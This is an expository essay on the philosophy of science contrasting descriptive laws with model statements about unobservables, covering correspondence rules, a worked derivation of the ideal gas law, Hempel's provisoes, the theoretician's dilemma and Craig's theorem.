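# Descriptive Laws and Model Statements: When Unobservable Mechanisms Earn a Place in Explanation

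## What are a descriptive law and a model statement?

In the philosophy of science, a descriptive law is a general statement about how observable things behave. A model statement is a statement about the unobservable entities or processes that scientists hold responsible for that behaviour. Physics, biology and psychology all contain both. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over how the two connect, whether science could manage without model statements, and what would justify believing them.

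A gas in a closed vessel is the usual example, because physicists describe it both ways. Boyle's law relates two quantities that anyone can measure with a gauge and a ruler. For a given quantity of gas at a fixed temperature, the pressure *p* times the volume *V* is constant, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Gay-Lussac's law adds that at a fixed volume the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature, on a suitable scale. In *What Is Science?*, the physicist Norman Campbell (1921) set these laws beside a very different account of the gas, in the chapter *The Explanation of Laws*. On this account, the gas consists of an immense number of tiny particles, the molecules, which fly about in all directions and collide with one another and with the walls. They fly faster when the gas is hotter. The pressure is the outward push of their impacts on the walls.

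The laws of Boyle and Gay-Lussac are descriptive laws. The claims about molecules are model statements, which together make up a model of the gas. Physicists can derive the laws from the model using further assumptions that relate molecules to gauge readings, but the laws and the model describe different things.

Philosophers and physicists use the word "observable" differently, as Rudolf Carnap (1966) pointed out in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*. For a philosopher, it covers what the senses perceive directly, such as blue, hard or hot. A physicist also counts a temperature of 80 degrees or a weight of 93 pounds, because a thermometer or a balance can measure it so easily. A philosopher may object that nobody observes an electric current, because the experimenter sees only a pointer at the mark 5.3 and infers the current. Carnap's physicist replies that the inference is short and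 the procedure so well established that nobody doubts the result. The definition of a descriptive law needs the physicist's wider sense. In the philosopher's sense, even Boyle's law would not qualify, since nobody directly perceives that a pressure is two atmospheres.

The vocabulary varies from author to author. Carnap wrote of "empirical laws" and "theoretical laws", and admitted that there was no generally accepted terminology. Campbell called descriptive laws "laws" and sets of model statements "theories", and insisted that a theory is not a law. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Carl Hempel (1958) distinguished two levels of science: "empirical generalization", where he placed Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and "theory formation", where he placed statements about atoms, magnetic fields or the Freudian superego.

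The philosopher Rom Harré (2012), in *Approaches to Realism*, is the easiest of them to misread, because he uses the word "model" for both kinds of statement. He calls molecules in random motion an "iconic model" of a gas, and an equation for the gas a "formal model" of it. His example of a formal model is van der Waals's equation, a corrected version of the simple gas law, which physicists reached by taking more seriously the idea that molecules are material objects. Someone who merely fits the equation's constant *b* to measurements of a particular gas has a descriptive law, but adding that *b* reflects the room the molecules take up makes a model statement, even though the equation stays the same.

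### Why generalising never reaches a molecule

Collecting more observations and generalising further leads a scientist to broader descriptive laws, not to model statements. Carnap showed this with the example of a heated iron bar. An experimenter heats the bar many times, finds that it expands every time, and concludes that this bar expands on heating. That is already a descriptive law, though it covers a single object. Tests on other pieces of iron support the wider law that all iron expands on heating, and further tests extend it to all metals, and then to all solid bodies. However general they are, all these laws are still about visible objects, lengths and temperatures.

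This path does not lead to a statement about the molecules in the bar. Carnap wrote that however long people watch stones, trees and flowers, they will never observe a molecule. The word "molecule" does not occur in any record of the observations, so no summary of the records can contain it. Somebody has to propose molecules as a hypothesis and then work out what the hypothesis implies for things that people can observe.

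The physicist James Clerk Maxwell reasoned this way in his textbook *Theory of Heat*. He had concluded that much of the energy of a hot body is energy of motion. Yet however hot the body gets, it does not move off as a whole in any direction, and each visible particle stays where it is. Heat must therefore be "a motion of parts too small to be observed separately", with different parts moving in different directions at the same time. In a solid, no part can ever get a noticeable distance from where it started. Maxwell inferred this hidden motion from the stillness of the visible parts, since there were no observed cases of molecular motion to generalise from.

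Campbell considered and rejected the idea that the model is only mechanics extended to a new case. The model does treat molecules as small hard bodies that obey the ordinary laws of mechanics, and those laws rest on observation of marbles and billiard balls. But he held that the model's most important claim is that there are molecules and that gases consist of them, and this claim is not an instance of any law of mechanics. He also doubted that wider generalisation would explain anything. Someone who asks why hydrogen expands on heating and hears that all gases do will immediately ask why all gases do.

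Descriptive laws and model statements differ in what they are about. They tend to differ in several other ways too, and those differences are easy to mistake for this one.

A descriptive law concerns only what people can observe, while a model statement concerns things they can't, and either kind may be certain or doubtful. Some writers call model statements "hypothetical laws", a label Carnap disliked because a descriptive law may be a shaky hypothesis too. Hempel gave the example that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it. This statement is descriptive, but it is false, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron sphere of the right size floats. By contrast, hardly anyone now doubts the model statement that gases consist of molecules. The philosopher Craig Dilworth (1991) wrote in *Principles, Laws and Theories* that laws express the facts of science while theories are by nature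 hypothetical "when first put forward", a qualification that limits his remark to how theories begin. A model statement starts as a conjecture because nobody can check it by looking, but evidence may later make it as secure as anything in science.

Generality is no better as a criterion. "The molecules in this bar are moving faster than they were this morning" is a model statement about one bar on one day, while "all solid bodies expand on heating" is a descriptive law that covers countless objects. Carnap's view that theoretical laws are more general than empirical ones is true of the great theories of physics, but not of every model statement. A descriptive law can also look like a report of a single fact. Physicists speak of the "fact" that the specific heat of copper is 0.090, but Carnap noted that the full statement is universal and applies to any solid piece of copper at any time. He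 reserved "fact" for particular events, such as the expansion of this iron bar at ten o'clock this morning.

Size is a closer but still rough match, since most unobservable processes are very small or very fast. Physicists count a large, steady electric field as observable because a simple apparatus can measure it, but they don't count a field that changes billions of times a second. Yet a physicist can imagine a gradual passage from one to the other, which raises the question of whether there is any real boundary between the observable and the unobservable.

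### Where observation ends

Carnap conceded that there is no sharp line between the observable and the unobservable. A man who hears his wife's voice from across the room has certainly observed it, but it is less clear whether he observes it over the telephone. Physicists say that they see things directly through an ordinary microscope, but it is less clear what they should say about an electron microscope or a particle's track in a bubble chamber. Carnap described a continuum from plain sensory observation to extremely indirect methods of detection. He thought any line across it "highly arbitrary" and left each author free to draw it where convenient.

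The philosopher Grover Maxwell (not the Maxwell of the *Theory of Heat*) drew a more radical conclusion from the same continuum in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962). He was attacking the view that molecules and electrons are fictions that are useful for organising observations. His series starts with looking through a vacuum and goes on through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. If only direct observation reveals real things, a person looking through a closed window can only infer that it is raining, and has to open the window to observe it. Molecules form a similar series, from hydrogen, far too small to see, through fatty acids, proteins and viruses up to diamonds and lumps of plastic, which are single molecules that anyone can hold. Maxwell thought it absurd to ask whether a virus, which only an electron microscope can show,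 exists to a slightly lesser extent than a polymer molecule that is visible in an optical microscope. He concluded that the line between observable and unobservable has no bearing on what exists, because where people draw it depends on human physiology, current knowledge and the instruments available.

He illustrated this with an invented scientist, Jones, who lives before the microscope and supposes that tiny organisms, "crobes", transmit disease. Jones has people disinfect whatever the sick have handled, and within ten years the death rate falls by 40 per cent. Philosophers say that crobes are unobservable in principle and therefore only a manner of speaking, but then somebody invents the microscope. Harré (1996) recounted a real case from the history of medicine in *From Observability to Manipulability*. William Harvey's model of the circulation of the blood included capillaries that no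 one had seen until Marcello Malpighi later observed them through a microscope.

Harré separated unobserved things that a better instrument might reveal from things that, as far as anyone knows, no instrument ever will. He held that the success of microscopes supports belief only in the first kind. Maxwell was bolder. He thought it extremely improbable that anyone would ever observe an electron directly, but he could imagine, without contradiction, a new sense organ that made it possible.

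Maxwell's argument is strong against its target. Even a perfectly sharp limit to human eyesight would be a fact about eyes, and it is hard to see how it could decide whether molecules exist. But the argument does not abolish the distinction between descriptive laws and model statements. A distinction can be vague and still real, like the one between day and night. Carnap remarked that the difference is usually great enough in practice to prevent dispute, and that all physicists would put the gas laws on one side and laws about single molecules on the other. Hempel agreed that his division was vague but added that his questions did not depend on exactly where the line fell. Bas van Fraassen later built an empiricist philosophy of science on a similarly vague boundary.

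Maxwell himself thought it would be "fatuous" to play down observation, because claims about unobservable things need something to confirm them. He proposed starting from "quickly decidable" sentences, which a competent speaker can very quickly assert or deny about the situation at hand. This is close to Campbell's test of universal agreement. Campbell asked how one could refute someone who denied that molecules exist. One can show this person gases and explain the theory, but if that fails, there is nothing further to show. If the person instead denied that the gauge had moved, everyone else could check by looking.

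Maxwell exposed a weakness in one way of distinguishing descriptive laws from model statements. Carnap classified laws by the terms they contain, and held that nobody can define a theoretical term using observable ones. Maxwell defined molecules as particles of matter, too small to be seen even with a microscope, which move rapidly, collide often and make up all gases. Every word in that definition is ordinary and also applies to visible things, yet the definition refers to something nobody can see. A writer could state the whole molecular model in ordinary words, so it is safer to classify a statement by what it is about than by the words it uses.

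### Data, phenomena and the melting point of lead

James Bogen and James Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that descriptive laws are not plain summaries of what people observe. Their main example is the law that lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel had given as a law about observable things.

Experimenters find the melting point of lead by taking repeated temperature readings. In a standard method, they put finely powdered lead in a thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading as soon as the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the lead, the observer may notice the change a moment late, and impurities in the sample also affect the result. The readings therefore scatter, even with good equipment. Each reading *tᵢ* is the true melting point *T* plus an error *eᵢ*. If the errors come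 from many small causes that act independently, are about equal in strength, raise the reading as often as they lower it, and add together, the readings will form roughly a bell curve, and their mean will be a good estimate of *T*. The experimenters report this mean with its standard error, which for *n* readings with standard deviation *s* is *s*/√*n*. The result might be 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees even if none of the readings was exactly 327.5.

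Bogen and Woodward called the individual readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. People observe data and use statistics and assumptions about error to infer phenomena, which theories then explain. A theory of the structure of lead may explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but it cannot explain why the fourth reading on a certain afternoon was 327.8, because that depended on the thermometer, the sample and the person reading it.

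Descriptive laws and model statements therefore both involve inference, but of different kinds. Averaging thermometer readings gives a better value for a temperature, the same quantity the thermometer measures. Inferring moving molecules from a hot bar introduces a new kind of thing. "Data" and "phenomena" are also not just new names for the two sides of the older distinction. Bogen and Woodward also counted the decay of the proton as a phenomenon, with bubble chamber photographs among the possible data, and a claim about protons is clearly a model statement.

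### The same contrast for an opaque system

Some systems, such as an animal observed in the wild or a machine with a sealed case, are known only by their inputs and outputs. For these systems, a descriptive law is a behavioural regularity, a general statement that links inputs to outputs. A model statement is a claim about what happens between the inputs and the outputs.

The same distinction applies in research on human memory. Bogen and Woodward listed reaction times and error rates as data, and recency effects as a phenomenon that psychologists infer from such data. The recency effect, the tendency to recall the last few items of a list better than those in the middle, is a behavioural regularity. The claim that the last items are still in a short-term store when recall begins is a model statement, because it refers to a store that does not appear in any list of recalled words. For an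 artificial system, "this AI system adds three-digit numbers correctly and often fails with longer ones" would be a behavioural regularity, and "it adds column by column and loses track of the carried digit" would be a model statement.

Whether something counts as unobservable in such cases depends on the observer's access to it. The inside of a sealed machine is hidden only from people who cannot open it, and capillaries were hidden only from people without microscopes. Maxwell imagined an extreme case, a "black box" that takes in data and produces perfectly accurate predictions of every possible observation. Its owner would have all the regularities but no model statements. Maxwell thought that unobserved causes of the observed events would still very probably exist, and that science would be unfinished until someone could explain why the box worked.

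## How can statements about unobservables imply a law about observables?

A model of a hidden interior explains nothing until it is connected to observable behaviour. Carnap pointed out that premises containing only theoretical terms, such as statements about molecules, cannot yield a law in observable terms, such as one about gauge readings. The only exceptions are trivial cases such as contradictory premises, which imply everything. Ernest Nagel raised the same problem about heat. In a passage quoted in lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, he asked how physicists can derive statements about temperature from assumptions in which the word does not appear.

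Statements about unobservables can imply a law about observables when they are combined with premises that contain both kinds of term. Carnap called these premises correspondence rules. One of his examples links an electromagnetic oscillation of a certain frequency to a visible greenish-blue colour. Another states that the temperature of a gas, as measured by a thermometer, is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Campbell called the whole set of rules the "Dictionary". Stating the model in ordinary words, as Grover Maxwell did, does not remove the need for such rules. For example, "Tiny particles strike the wall" does not imply where the needle of a gauge will stand.

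Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, gives the example of a magnet. Iron filings cling to a metal bar, so the bar is a magnet. If somebody breaks it in two, both halves are magnets, whose poles attract or repel each other. So if the halves hang close together on long threads, they will turn until they lie in a straight line. The argument starts and ends with observables. Correspondence rules connect the filings to magnetism and magnetism to the hanging bars, and the theory of magnetism supplies the steps in between.

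### Definitions, reduction sentences and partial interpretation

The simplest correspondence rule would be an explicit definition, which gives an observable condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the theoretical term to apply. Hempel's example was specific gravity, which is a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's, and we can replace "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" in this law without changing its content.

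Psychologists hoped to treat mental states in the same way. Edward Tolman and his colleagues explained the statement "the rat expects food at this spot" by describing a test. The rat is hungry and has learned to run along a path. The experimenter now puts it on that path and blocks the way. Several other paths lead off, one of them straight towards the spot. They took the statement to mean that, if all these conditions hold, the rat will run down the path leading straight to the spot.

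Taken as a definition, this statement has an absurd consequence, which Hempel showed using an argument of Carnap's. In standard logic, "if C then E" is false only when C is true and E is false. A rat asleep in its cage is not on the path, so C is false and the whole conditional is true. By definition, the sleeping rat therefore expects food at the spot, as does a rat that has just eaten or one that has never seen the maze. The conditional could instead be read causally, to mean that the test conditions would make the rat run, but Hempel thought the idea of causal necessity was then too unclear to support a definition.

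Carnap solved this problem by moving the test conditions to the front. Write Q for "expects food at the spot". The faulty definition has the form Q ↔ (C → E), where the double arrow means "if and only if". Carnap's reduction sentence has the form C → (Q ↔ E), which means that if the rat is under the test conditions, then it expects food at the spot if and only if it runs down the path towards it. This sentence is true of the sleeping rat, but it implies nothing about what the rat expects. Tolman and his colleagues evidently wanted this reading, since they added that a rat that does not take the path under the same conditions does not expect food there.

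A reduction sentence fixes the meaning of a term only for cases under test, so a scientist can add more reduction sentences for different tests. Suppose a second sentence states that a rat shut in at the spot expects food there if and only if it searches the floor. The two sentences together imply that a rat which would take the direct path in the maze would also search the floor. This claim about observable behaviour could be false. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, notes that Carnap had pointed out this consequence. An experiment can therefore count against a set of reduction sentences, so the set is more than a convention about words.

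Many correspondence rules are looser still. Hempel allowed any sentence that connects theoretical terms with terms people already understand, and called the result a partial interpretation. The temperature rule for gases shows why he needed this freedom, because it connects a reading of gauge and thermometer only with an average over all the molecules. An enormous number of molecular arrangements are compatible with a single reading, so the rule gives no observable criterion for the speed of any one molecule.

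Carnap thought it an advantage that such interpretations stay incomplete, because physicists keep finding new ways to measure a quantity, and each adds a rule. If "temperature" simply meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, nothing could have a temperature above mercury's boiling point. The physicist Percy Bridgman accepted this kind of consequence and held that, strictly speaking, each way of measuring electric current has its own concept of current. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite went further than Carnap, arguing that a theory cannot grow if its terms have explicit observable definitions. Hempel replied that scientists can always change a definition without committing a logical fault. He found no general proof that theoretical terms can't be defined by observables, but he also found that nobody had such definitions for most terms in use.

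Later philosophers tried to define theoretical terms by the theory as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes David Lewis's 1970 proposal that these terms refer to the only set of entities that makes the theory true. Under this proposal, if two sets would make the theory true, the terms refer to nothing. Carnap allowed a range of interpretations, which further rules could narrow.

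### From bouncing molecules to the gas law

The gas law shows what correspondence rules contribute to an actual derivation. The physics needs the following premises.

| Premise | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| The gas consists of a very large number *N* of identical molecules, each of mass *m*. | Model statement |
| The molecules obey Newton's laws and move at random, equally in all directions. | Model statement |
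| They take up negligible room and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. | Model statement |
| They bounce off the walls without losing energy. | Model statement |
| The pressure *p* on a gauge equals the average force per unit area from molecules striking the wall. | Correspondence rule |
| The mass *M* on a balance equals *Nm*. | Correspondence rule |
| The temperature *T* on a thermometer, in kelvins, is related to the molecules' mean kinetic energy by ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT*. | Correspondence rule |

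The angle brackets stand for an average over all the molecules, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

A molecule of mass *m* in a cubic box with sides of length *L* moves towards the right-hand wall at speed *v*ₓ. It bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum in that direction goes from *mv*ₓ to −*mv*ₓ, a change of 2*mv*ₓ. To strike the same wall again, it has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2*L*, which takes 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Force is change of momentum divided by time, so the molecule's average force on the wall is 2*mv*ₓ ÷ (2*L*/*v*ₓ) = *mv*ₓ²/*L*.

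All *N* molecules together push with a force of *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/*L*. The wall has an area of *L*², and the box has a volume *V* of *L*³. Dividing the force by the area gives the pressure:

*p* = *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/*V*

A molecule's full speed *v* combines its motion in three directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem *v*² is the sum of the three squared components. Since the molecules favour no direction, each component contributes a third of the average, and ⟨*v*ₓ²⟩ = ⅓⟨*v*²⟩. Hence

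*pV* = ⅓*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩

which is the equation in Lumen Learning's *Kinetic Theory*. The derivation followed the molecule as if it never met another one, but collisions within the gas do not spoil the result. Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* assumes only that the number of molecules at each speed stays the same over time, whatever the numbers are. Physicists at first gave all the molecules the same speed and later replaced this with a spread of speeds, and the equation holds either way.

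This is not yet a descriptive law, because the right-hand side is all about molecules. The temperature rule removes them. The right-hand side equals ⅔*N* times the mean kinetic energy ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩, and the rule puts (3/2)*kT* in place of that energy:

*pV* = ⅔*N* × (3/2)*kT* = *NkT*

In a sealed vessel, *N* does not change, so *pV*/*T* is constant. A gauge, a ruler and a thermometer are enough to check this. The relation reduces to Boyle's law at constant temperature and to Gay-Lussac's law at constant volume.

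The same premises give the speed of the molecules. A physics textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, rearranges the temperature rule to give a typical speed, the square root of ⟨*v*²⟩, as √(3*kT*/*m*). A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the typical speed is therefore

√(3 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ÷ 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶) ≈ 517 metres per second.

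Carnap noted that when physicists first developed the theory, nobody knew the mass of a molecule or how many molecules there were in a cubic centimetre of gas. Calculating the typical molecular speed requires neither. Since *Nm* is the mass of the whole gas, *M*, we can write *pV* = ⅓*M*⟨*v*²⟩, and the typical speed is √(3*p*/density). Nitrogen at 300 kelvins and ordinary atmospheric pressure, 101,325 pascals, has a density of 1.138 kilograms per cubic metre, which again gives 517 metres per second. Given the correspondence rules, we can therefore calculate this unobservable speed from measurements made with a gauge, a ruler and a balance.

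The argument here depends on the temperature rule, which has support apart from the gas law, though it may look as if it was chosen to give the right answer. Li (2025), in *Temperature and Distribution*, lecture notes based on Richard Feynman's, explains that two different gases in equilibrium have the same mean kinetic energy, so the heavier molecules move more slowly. Two gases left in contact also come to the same thermometer reading, so mean kinetic energy behaves as temperature should.

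Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the rule linking temperature to mean molecular kinetic energy. Paul Needham denies that gas temperature reduces to mean molecular kinetic energy, and doubts that one can separate the linking rules from the theory meant to provide the explanation. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel's account, in which one theory follows from another with the help of such rules. The gas law can be derived whether temperature *is* mean kinetic energy or merely varies with it, so the law cannot settle the dispute.

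### Why the law does not imply the model

The deduction runs only from the model to the law. The statement that *pV*/*T* is constant contains no term for molecules, so by Carnap's reasoning nothing about molecules follows from it. Other models can yield the same law. Newton derived Boyle's law from a gas whose stationary particles repel their nearest neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them.

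Kuipers (1982) found an apparent exception to the usual expectation that the gas law is only evidence for the kinetic hypothesis. The hypothesis can be derived from the law and the temperature rule, since *pV* = *NkT* and ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT* together give *pV* = ⅓*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩. But the molecules in this conclusion come from the temperature rule, which already mentions them. The derivation also yields only this equation, and it does not follow that the molecules obey Newton's laws or that their impacts on the wall move the gauge.

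### Laws that follow only approximately

Even when a model does imply a law, that law often differs slightly from the one scientists started with. For example, Newton's mechanics and his law of gravitation imply that Kepler's laws of planetary motion hold approximately, on the assumption that the pulls of bodies other than the Sun are negligible. Textbooks commonly present Kepler's laws themselves as a consequence of Newton's theory, which Hempel, who counted gravitational fields among the unobservables, called not quite accurate in a footnote to *The Theoretician's Dilemma*.

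Newton's theory and the known masses imply that Kepler's laws are strictly false, though very nearly true. Kepler's first law states that each planet moves in an ellipse. In Newton's theory, a single planet circling the Sun would trace an exact ellipse, but real planets don't because they attract one another. Kepler's third law states that the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for all planets. In Newton's theory, even without the other planets, this ratio is proportional to the mass of the Sun plus the mass of the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its ratio should be about a tenth of one per cent higher than that of a very light planet.

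With gases the correction comes from two of the model statements. A chemistry textbook from BCcampus lists among the theory's assumptions that the molecules' own volume is negligible and that they neither attract nor repel one another. Both are false of real molecules, and van der Waals's equation takes account of this. For one mole of gas, a fixed number of molecules, it reads

(*p* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*

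where *R* is *k* times the number of molecules in a mole. Besides *b*, the room that the molecules take up, the equation contains a term for their attraction, *a*/*V*². The molecules behind pull back a molecule that is about to strike the wall, so it strikes less hard. In a denser gas more molecules strike the wall, and each has more molecules pulling on it, so the effect grows with the square of the density.

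For a mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvins in a 25-litre vessel, where the pressure is roughly atmospheric, the simple law and van der Waals's equation predict pressures that differ by less than a tenth of one per cent. In a vessel of a tenth of a litre, the simple law predicts about 249 bar and van der Waals's equation about 270. So the model implies where the simple law will be accurate and where it will fail.

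Craver's *Structures of Scientific Theories* describes how the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner fitted such cases into an account of deduction. On his account, scientists deduce a corrected version of the old law, often from a restricted version of the new theory. If the old law needs a lot of correction, it is better to say the new theory has replaced it. Whether a model explains a law better by correcting it is a separate question about explanation.

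### Hempel's provisoes

Thirty years after *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel argued in *Provisoes* that the corrected laws do not, in general, follow strictly from the theory. If they did, approximation would be a minor problem. His own magnet example has gaps at every step. Filings may cling to a lead bar coated with glue, so they do not prove that the bar is a magnet. Philosophers had long discussed the difficulty of inferring causes from effects, but Hempel thought they had neglected the steps from theory back to observation. Even if the bar is a magnet and somebody breaks it, the hanging halves need not swing into line. Another strong magnetic field could turn them parallel to each other, or a draught could blow them about. If the bar was very hot when it broke, the halves may not be magnetic at all.

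Hempel called the unstated assumption that nothing of this kind happens a "proviso". It is the assumption that the factors a scientist has taken into account are all the factors that affect the outcome in the case at hand. It concerns the facts, not the scientist's knowledge of them. To predict the motion of a double star from the two stars' mutual attraction, an astronomer has to assume that there is no friction, electric or magnetic force, or radiation pressure, and that there are no "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Newton's theory does not imply that any of these influences is absent.

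Adding the proviso as a premise restores the deduction. The theory, the double star's state today and the proviso together imply the star's state next year. But the theory, its correspondence rules and the observed starting conditions were supposed to be enough without a proviso. A single proviso can't be built into the theory either, because each application needs its own. Pierre Duhem had argued that a hypothesis implies nothing observable without many other hypotheses. Hempel went further and concluded that even the complete set of hypotheses does not imply an observation.

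Carnap suggested that correspondence rules might state only probabilities, which would allow for occasional interference. Hempel answered that the theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often draughts or stray magnets disturb an experiment. Michael Friedman suggested to Hempel a better proviso for the double star. Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, so the proviso can be that the total force on each star equals the pull of the other. But an astronomer who uses this proviso still has to assume that no force has been left out of the total.

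If scientists can blame any failed prediction on some unspecified disturbance, their theory predicts nothing. Craver reports the worry that a law with such a clause amounts to the truism that it holds unless it does not, and notes that John Earman and John Roberts have argued against criticisms of this sort. Hempel answered that scientists normally look only for disturbances of a kind that some accepted theory recognises, because those are the only ones they can check for. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and then found Neptune.

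Researchers cannot always find the source of a deviant result. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny oil drops and found that all were whole multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that they had partly evaporated or that the battery had run down. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results. Nobody ever fully determined their source. Other researchers could not generally reproduce them, while Millikan's value held up in quite different applications, and physicists gradually stopped paying attention to Ehrenhaft. Millikan's laboratory diaries also contained unpublished deviant readings. Physicists had good grounds for siding with Millikan, but they had not shown that a proviso had failed in Ehrenhaft's laboratory.

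The gas law has provisoes too, and one of them is hard to state without mentioning molecules. The derivation assumed that *N*, the number of molecules, was constant. But when dinitrogen tetroxide gas is heated, its molecules split in two. In a sealed vessel its weight stays the same, but *N* rises, so the pressure goes up faster than the temperature. A chemist can see this change because the product is brown, but no list of visible signs would cover every gas. Hempel thought that provisoes in general need theoretical terms, and he counted this against proposals to eliminate those terms from science.

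## Could science keep the laws and drop the unobservables?

Hempel's point about provisoes came late in a long dispute over whether science needs theoretical terms. The argument against them is that if a physicist successfully uses the molecular model to infer some instrument readings from others, then some law connects the readings directly, and the physicist could keep that law and drop the molecules.

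Hempel quoted two American psychologists on this point. Clark Hull asked in 1943 why, given a secure chain of equations from observable conditions to observable results, anyone should "use several equations where one would do?" In 1953 B. F. Skinner described a causal chain with three links: an event that the experimenter can observe and control, a second link that is usually hidden, and observable behaviour. Unless the chain has a weak spot, the first link determines the second and the second determines the third, so a psychologist can study the third as a function of the first and avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions".

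Suppose an animal's thirst rises by two units for every hour without water, and it drinks five millilitres for every unit of thirst. Then it drinks ten millilitres for every hour without water. This last law makes the same predictions about drinking as the first two, without mentioning thirst.

Hempel turned the idea into an argument about the terms and principles of any theory, which he called the theoretician's dilemma:

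1. If they serve their purpose, they are unnecessary, because laws that connect the observables directly could replace them.
2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
3. Either they serve their purpose or they do not.
4. Therefore they are unnecessary.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The third premise is a truth of logic, and the second is hard to dispute because hardly anyone would defend a term that achieves nothing. The argument therefore depends on the first premise. Its defenders have to show that replacement laws always exist and that those laws serve every purpose a theory has.

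### A term that really can go

Specific gravity, which Hempel treated as unobservable for illustration, is easy to replace. Suppose a hollow iron sphere weighs 300 grams and has a volume of 500 cubic centimetres, while 1,000 cubic centimetres of water weigh 1,000 grams. The sphere's specific gravity is 0.6 and the water's is 1, so the sphere will float.

Using the term gives a better answer here than the cruder law that iron sinks in water, but we can make the same prediction without it by dividing each weight by the corresponding volume and comparing the results.

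This worked because specific gravity has an explicit definition. Most theoretical terms have none, so a general defence of the first premise needs a method that works without definitions, and logicians have found two.

### Craig's theorem

The logician William Craig published the first of these methods in 1953. It applies to any theory whose axioms and correspondence rules can be stated exactly and whose vocabulary can be divided into theoretical and observable terms. From such a theory, it produces new axioms that contain only observable terms and have the same observable consequences.

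The first step is to list everything the theory implies in observable terms. A computer can generate every proof in the theory, starting with the shortest, record what each one proves, and delete every theorem that contains a theoretical term. This leaves an endless list, *O*₁, *O*₂, *O*₃ and so on. For the kinetic theory of gases, the list would include Boyle's law and Gay-Lussac's law, along with countless rewordings of both.

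Hempel showed that such a list allows every deduction from one observation to another that the original theory allows. Suppose a physicist observes that the temperature of a sealed gas has doubled and uses the theory to deduce that its pressure has doubled. Then the theory implies the sentence "if the temperature has doubled, the pressure has doubled", which is on the list because it contains no theoretical term. This sentence and the observation together imply that the pressure has doubled. The same reasoning applies to every such deduction.

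A list is not yet a set of axioms. Logicians require axioms to be decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can determine in a finite number of steps whether any given sentence is one of them. Matos (2014) explains in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* that without such a procedure, nobody could tell whether a sequence of sentences was a proof. The list does not provide one. The computer will eventually print any sentence that is on the list, but someone waiting for a sentence that is not on it will wait forever without learning whether it is about to appear. Some sets that a computer can list are undecidable. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, gives the example of the logical truths of a language with a single two-place predicate, such as "is larger than".

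Craig got round the difficulty with a trick. He replaced the *n*-th sentence on the list with the same sentence repeated *n* times and joined by "and", written ∧:

*O*₁

*O*₂ ∧ *O*₂

*O*₃ ∧ *O*₃ ∧ *O*₃

and so on. Repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content. Each new axiom implies the sentence it replaces, and that sentence implies the new axiom, so the two sets have the same consequences. But the number of copies now records the sentence's place on the list.

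This makes the new set decidable. To check whether "all ravens are black", repeated four times, is an axiom, we run the computer until it has printed four sentences. The candidate is an axiom if and only if the fourth sentence is "all ravens are black". It doesn't matter if the same sentence appears later in ninetieth place, because the axiom for that place has ninety copies. Some candidates may divide into copies in more than one way, since the repeated sentence can itself contain an "and", but there are only finitely many ways, and each needs one such check.

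Craig therefore proved that replacement laws exist for any theory that meets his conditions. If a theory's only purpose is to let us deduce some observations from others, the first premise of the dilemma is true.

### What Craig's axioms are like

Hull asked for one equation in place of several, but Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, even when a few laws would have been enough. Putnam (1979), in *Craig's theorem*, points out that every theory has a trivial set of axioms, which consists of all its theorems. Craig's set is not much better, since it contains every observable consequence of the theory in one wording or another. Scientists normally value axioms because a few of them imply a great deal. Craig himself wrote that his axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Ketland quotes, called the method "bizarre trickery".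 Craig also showed that for some theories no finite set of observable axioms could replace his infinite one, and that no general method can tell which theories these are.

The method also requires the original theory, because the computer makes its list by working out proofs from the theory's axioms. Carnap described an experiment that illustrates the problem. Physicists hung a bar with a metal ball at each end from a long wire, and piled lead bricks near one of the balls. The ball moved towards the bricks by a fraction of a millimetre, as Newton's theory of gravitation implied it would. People had long known that apples fall and that the moon goes round the earth, but before Newton nobody could have predicted this result. The Craig axioms for Newton's theory would include it, but somebody had to think of gravitation before anyone could write those axioms down.

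An opponent of unobservables can answer that this is a point about discovery, and that the origin of a set of axioms does not affect its truth. Someone could use Newton's theory as a calculating device and believe only the Craig axioms. Ketland notes that Craig's method gives such a sceptic something to believe. This is a fair defence of the sceptic's beliefs, but anyone who offers it concedes that scientists would still have to work with theoretical terms.

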